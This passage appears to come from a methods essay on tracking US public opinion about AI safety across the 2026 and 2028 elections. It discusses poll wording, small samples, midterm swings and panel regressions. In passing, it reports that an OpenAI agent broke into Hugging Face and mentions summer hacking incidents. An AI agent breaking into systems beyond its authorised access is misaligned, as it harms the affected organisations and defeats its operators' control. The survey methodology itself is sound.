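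ANES planned a pilot survey for just after the 2026 midterms to test questions for 2028. In *Call for Proposals for the ANES 2026 Pilot Study*, Valentino, Iyengar and colleagues asked scholars to submit ideas by 17 April, three months before OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. The plan also included a brief new interview with the panel. That interview matters more than the main pilot survey, which will have only a little over 1,000 respondents, too few to study single states or districts. If the interview includes a question on AI safety, researchers will have a record of the panel's views from before the 2028 campaign.

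Other surveys can supply a baseline for 2026, though with different questions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 people about AI, almost exactly the number the invented example calls for. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers by party to the same core questions from about 1,300 people in February and March and again in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, so a third could show whether the summer's hacking incidents had moved the parties apart, but with about 600 supporters of each party it would probably miss a change smaller than eight points.

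The survey with the most consistent wording is even smaller. Jones (2024) built an open system that asks 11 people a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and it had collected 8,551 responses when he described it. Daily data could date a sudden change in opinion to within a month or two, which no election survey can do. But the question doesn't measure opinion on AI safety, because someone who wants strict safety tests can also agree with the statement.

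### When the wording changes

In September 2026, half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, according to a poll reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). Three weeks later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll that put the figure at 64%. Public opinion may have moved a little in between, but the AP-NORC poll covered all adults, and its question was probably worded differently. Treating the two polls as one series would show a 14-point jump, larger than the nine-point critical moment in the invented example.

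Poll questions about which party is better on AI are just as unreliable. A week after Rothschild reported a small Republican edge, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage.

Question wording can also create a partisan gap. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. A pollster who mentions China will therefore probably find a wider gap between the parties than one who doesn't. Either wording is fair, but a researcher has to use the same one in every survey.

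Survey questions about AI sometimes have to be reworded as the technology changes. To keep results comparable, researchers usually ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new version for one round. If the old wording gives a party gap of 14 points and the new wording gives 20, they need to subtract six points from later results before comparing them with earlier ones. The ANES pilot allows for such experiments.

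### Questions about something else

Polls and votes on data centres are plentiful, but they are a poor measure of opinion on AI safety. Another reason for this is that voters may be reacting to technology companies more broadly. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, connected voters' frustration to their longstanding distrust of big technology companies, especially social media platforms. If he is right, some of the votes against data centres express a grievance older than the current AI boom.

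Even a survey question about regulating AI models can concern a different harm. *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) surveyed people in states and congressional districts on proposals for regulating AI. The first set covered programs that help decide insurance claims, loans and hiring, and its stated aims were privacy, security and freedom from bias. Someone could favour every proposal in that set and have no view on whether the government should block a model that might help make a biological weapon.

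### The midterm swing

Some results from November 2026 look like the start of a critical election. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). But the president's party almost always loses ground at midterms. Researchers could use the record of those losses since 1862 in Brookings' *Congressional Elections* (2026) to estimate how large a swing to expect before attributing any of the 2026 swing to AI.

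Knight (2014), in *An Econometric Evaluation of Competing Explanations for The Midterm Gap*, examined three explanations for why the president's party loses votes at midterms: voters may prefer to support the opposition, whoever is president; some of the people who turned out for the president may stay at home; or public opinion, unusually favourable to the winner two years earlier, may return to normal. All three would have helped Democrats in 2026 even if AI had not been an issue. The simplest way to avoid mistaking these effects for a shift over AI is to compare presidential elections with each other (2028 with 2024) and midterms with each other (2030 with 2026).

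A bad year for one party can also distort the partisan gap on AI safety. Suppose 60 of 100 Republicans favour compulsory testing. Fifteen of the 100, fed up with the president, start calling themselves independents, and 13 of those 15 favour testing. Of the remaining 85 Republicans, 47 favour it, or 55%. The gap with the Democrats has widened by about five points although nobody has changed their mind about AI, and it will narrow again if the 15 return. In the steady-growth history, the gap takes two years to grow that much.

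### Opinions that follow the party

The mistake that would be hardest to spot is to see a growing gap and conclude that AI safety is moving voters between the parties, when loyal partisans are only adopting their party's view. Carsey and Layman dealt with this by interviewing the same people more than once, and researchers could do the same for AI with two equations:

Party in 2028 = a × Party in 2026 + b × Opinion in 2026

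Opinion in 2028 = c × Opinion in 2026 + d × Party in 2026

Party is coded 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, and opinion is coded 1 for people who favour strict AI rules and 0 for those who oppose them. If b is 0.04, then among people who belonged to the same party in 2026, those who favoured strict rules that year are four percentage points more likely to be Democrats in 2028 than those who opposed them. If d is 0.20, then among people who held the same opinion in 2026, those who were Democrats that year are 20 points more likely than Republicans to favour strict rules in 2028. With those values, the parties would be changing people's minds about AI safety far more than AI safety was changing their party. An electoral realignment would need a larger b that stayed above zero after 2028.

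Many people have never thought about AI safety testing and will answer a question about it almost at random, so their answer in 2026 is a poor guide to what they believe. This method therefore underestimates b. The error in d is much smaller, because people know which party they belong to. As a result, a researcher could conclude too readily that voters were following their leaders. Asking four or five questions about AI safety and averaging the answers would help, because random errors tend to cancel out, especially if the panel answered them before the 2028 campaign began.
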